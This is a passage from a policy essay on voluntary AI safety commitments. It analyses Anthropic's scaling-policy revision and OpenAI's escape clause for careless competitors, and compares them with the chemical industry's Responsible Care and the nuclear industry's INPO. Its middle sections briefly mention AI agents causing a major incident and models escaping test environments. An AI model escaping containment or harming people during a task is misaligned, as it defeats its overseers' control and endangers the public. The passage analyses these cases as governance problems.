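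Anthropic is formally right, because it had changed the policy several times before and published each change. But people tie themselves to a mast because they expect to want to get free later, so if employees really described the policy that way, outsiders had good reason to think it would hold when it became hard to keep.

Anthropic didn't cheat in the model's sense, though, since it announced the change on the day it took effect and never earned T in secret. It has also disclosed small failures. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. That explanation is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company can respond to a missed deadline by giving itself more time.

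In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this was right. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the commitments don't cover. Its delay to pretraining in November is consistent with that statement, so some of the conduct has continued after the promise ended. But competitors can't plan around an optional pause, which makes it less useful as part of a pact.

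### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its safety framework, which requires safeguards on any model with "High" or "Critical" abilities in areas such as cyberattacks. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a model that dangerous without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's reason is a form of the marginal-risk argument. Once another developer has made a dangerous model available without safeguards, the risk to the world is higher, and OpenAI's precautions can do less to reduce it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm rigorously that this has happened before it changes its own safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay stricter than the other developer's.

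Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out. The last condition could let safeguards weaken step by step. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10. If a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards at 4, OpenAI could go down to 5, and if someone else then releases one at 2, it could go down to 3. The most careless developer would set the standard for everyone, which is what Anthropic said it feared. The condition on overall risk should prevent much of this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

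The two companies' clauses look similar but treat uncertainty in opposite ways:

| | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The promise | Delay a highly capable model until its safeguards are good enough | Keep the required safeguards on dangerous models |
| When it applies | If Anthropic clearly leads, or all close competitors are demonstrably careful | Unless a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
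| If nobody knows what competitors are doing | No duty to delay | The safeguards stay |
| What remains if the promise doesn't apply | The protections Anthropic maintains whatever others do | Safeguards stricter than the competitor's |

Laboratories know little about each other's precautions, so the third row matters most in practice. OpenAI needs evidence before it can relax its promise, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once it has evidence. On this point, OpenAI's clause is better for a pact. Anthropic's promise is more ambitious where it applies, because it can delay development as well as release.

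An escape clause can help a pact last. A company that has no honest way out of a promise may break it in secret, or never make it. A clause like OpenAI's is also a mild threat, since a developer that releases a careless model can expect competition from a less restricted OpenAI. But this works only if people can agree on which safeguards are "comparable". In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, which would make that judgement easier.

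The clause was still part of the framework that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to in September 2026, when the company first classified a model as Critical. Since the summer, however, OpenAI has mostly been more cautious. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its new requirements slow down its releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. OpenAI took these steps after its own agents had caused a major incident and while investigators were watching, so they are weak evidence of what it would do in a quieter year.

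### The pledge that nobody cancelled

The 2023 White House commitments have formally lasted the longest. They remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI ended, but no company had to choose whether to stay, because nobody cancelled them.

That is weak evidence of durability. Nobody monitors the commitments, so k could be large enough to make d^k almost zero. The model predicts that companies will then keep only the promises that are no burden or that they have some other reason to keep. They also have no reason to withdraw, because they can quietly ignore a promise without attracting the attention that withdrawing would. A pact with inspections might lose a signatory or two and still constrain the others much more.

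Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after signing, companies could publish a report listing what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. The report would take little effort, and outsiders would know when to ask questions.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have had voluntary pacts for much longer. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, partly to win back the public's trust. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but in the early years they assessed themselves, and the programme had no explicit penalties for members that didn't follow the codes.

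Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used data on toxic releases, which federal law requires plants to report, from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size and industry. This let them compare programme members with companies that had never joined.

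The members improved more slowly than the non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because some companies join for the reputation and leave the work to others. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the figures don't capture. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants and found that the members' plants polluted about 16% more.

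The same two researchers found in another study that members had fewer accidents, probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. In the model's terms, carelessness about accidents had a low T even without a penalty. AI pacts may therefore be better at preventing escapes from test environments, which embarrass the laboratory and get it sued, than harms that nobody can trace to one company.

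AI safety pacts are harder to evaluate than the chemical industry's pact was. King and Lenox could do their study because the law required every large chemical plant to report its releases, whether or not it had joined the pact. Nobody has ten years of comparable figures on AI companies' precautions.

### What happened in the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant, which is why Joseph Rees (1994) called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

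About every two years, INPO visits each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people work and then rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the operators' chief executives, who have had to attend meetings where their peers learned who was doing badly. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

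Peer pressure wasn't always enough without a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the top executives soon left.

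American reactors became much more reliable during the 1980s. It's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, since the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The table compares the two older schemes with the White House Accord.

| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | The company itself | Visiting teams with staff from other operators | An auditor the company hires |
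| Who hears the result | Mainly the company | Other chief executives and the insurer | The company's board |
| Price of a bad result | No explicit penalty | Higher premiums, embarrassment and possibly a shutdown by the regulator | No stated penalty |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

The Accord looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, though it does at least have outside auditors, and now deadlines for hiring them.

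The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be hard to copy for AI. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies whose customers paid for safety improvements through their electricity bills. An operator that cut corners couldn't win customers from a more careful one, so it gained little more by breaking the pact than by keeping it. Operators could also show each other everything, while AI companies guard trade secrets and have to worry about antitrust law. AI companies in a pact can also lose customers to outsiders whose models anyone can download. A foreign nuclear operator's carelessness might frighten the American public, but that operator couldn't take an American plant's customers.

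The "hostages" part of the comparison works better. After the attack on Hugging Face, regulators looked into several laboratories, including some whose models had nothing to do with it. That risk gives each company a reason to care about the others' precautions, and might persuade them to accept inspections by competitors' staff. But a company that hopes to win the race has much less reason to protect the industry's reputation than an electricity company that expects to run the same plant for 40 years.

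### How each response changes a company's choice

The table shows which terms in the model each kind of response to AI pacts mainly affects:

| Response | Main effect | What it does to a pact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticism of a broken promise | Lowers T and may shorten k | Strengthens it |
| Criticism of all promises as worthless | Lowers R | Weakens it |
| Refusal by a close competitor | Lowers R | Weakens it |
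| Lawsuit over harm or deception | Lowers T and shortens k | Strengthens it, but may put companies off signing |
| Antitrust lawsuit over a slowdown | Lowers R | Weakens it |
| Open release | Lowers R alone, or T, R and P together | Weakens it, or makes no difference |
| Legislation | Lowers T, shortens k and may raise R | Strengthens the promises it covers |

Critics help most when they distinguish companies that keep their promises from those that don't. Customers and employees can act on the difference if a watchdog shows that one laboratory ran a test and another skipped it. But when critics treat every pledge as public relations, a company gets the same bad press whether or not it keeps its word, so keeping it brings expense and no benefit. The people who dismissed all laboratories' promises after Anthropic's revision may well have been right that the promises were worth little, but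 that attitude makes careful companies less willing to pay for precautions.

A company's refusal to join a pact matters only if the company competes closely with the signatories and gains speed by staying out. Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code probably did little damage, because the AI Act binds Meta anyway. A developer that stayed out of a pact on delays would do much more damage.

Lawsuits over harm make it riskier for a company to break a pact secretly, since a court can order it to hand over internal documents that no evaluator has seen. But lawsuits over deception give companies a reason not to make promises, because a company that promises nothing can avoid many of them. Courts could therefore strengthen existing pacts while making new ones harder to agree on.

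How an open release affects a pact depends on which companies lose customers to it. A cheap open-weight model that is good enough for most office work pushes down every laboratory's prices, as in the third row of the earlier table. An open model close to the frontier, released without the tests that signatories wait for, takes customers mainly from the companies that wait. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which gives a pact some protection, but signatories could lose it if each test took longer than that gap.

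Legislation can strengthen a pact by letting regulators inspect companies and fine those that break a promise. It can also bind competitors that never signed, so that companies no longer fall behind them by keeping the promise. Disclosure rules can make it harder for a company to relax its promises quietly. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

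A law affects only the promises it covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices the law doesn't require. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Both companies can still loosen the promises that go beyond the law without changing the documents that regulators enforce.
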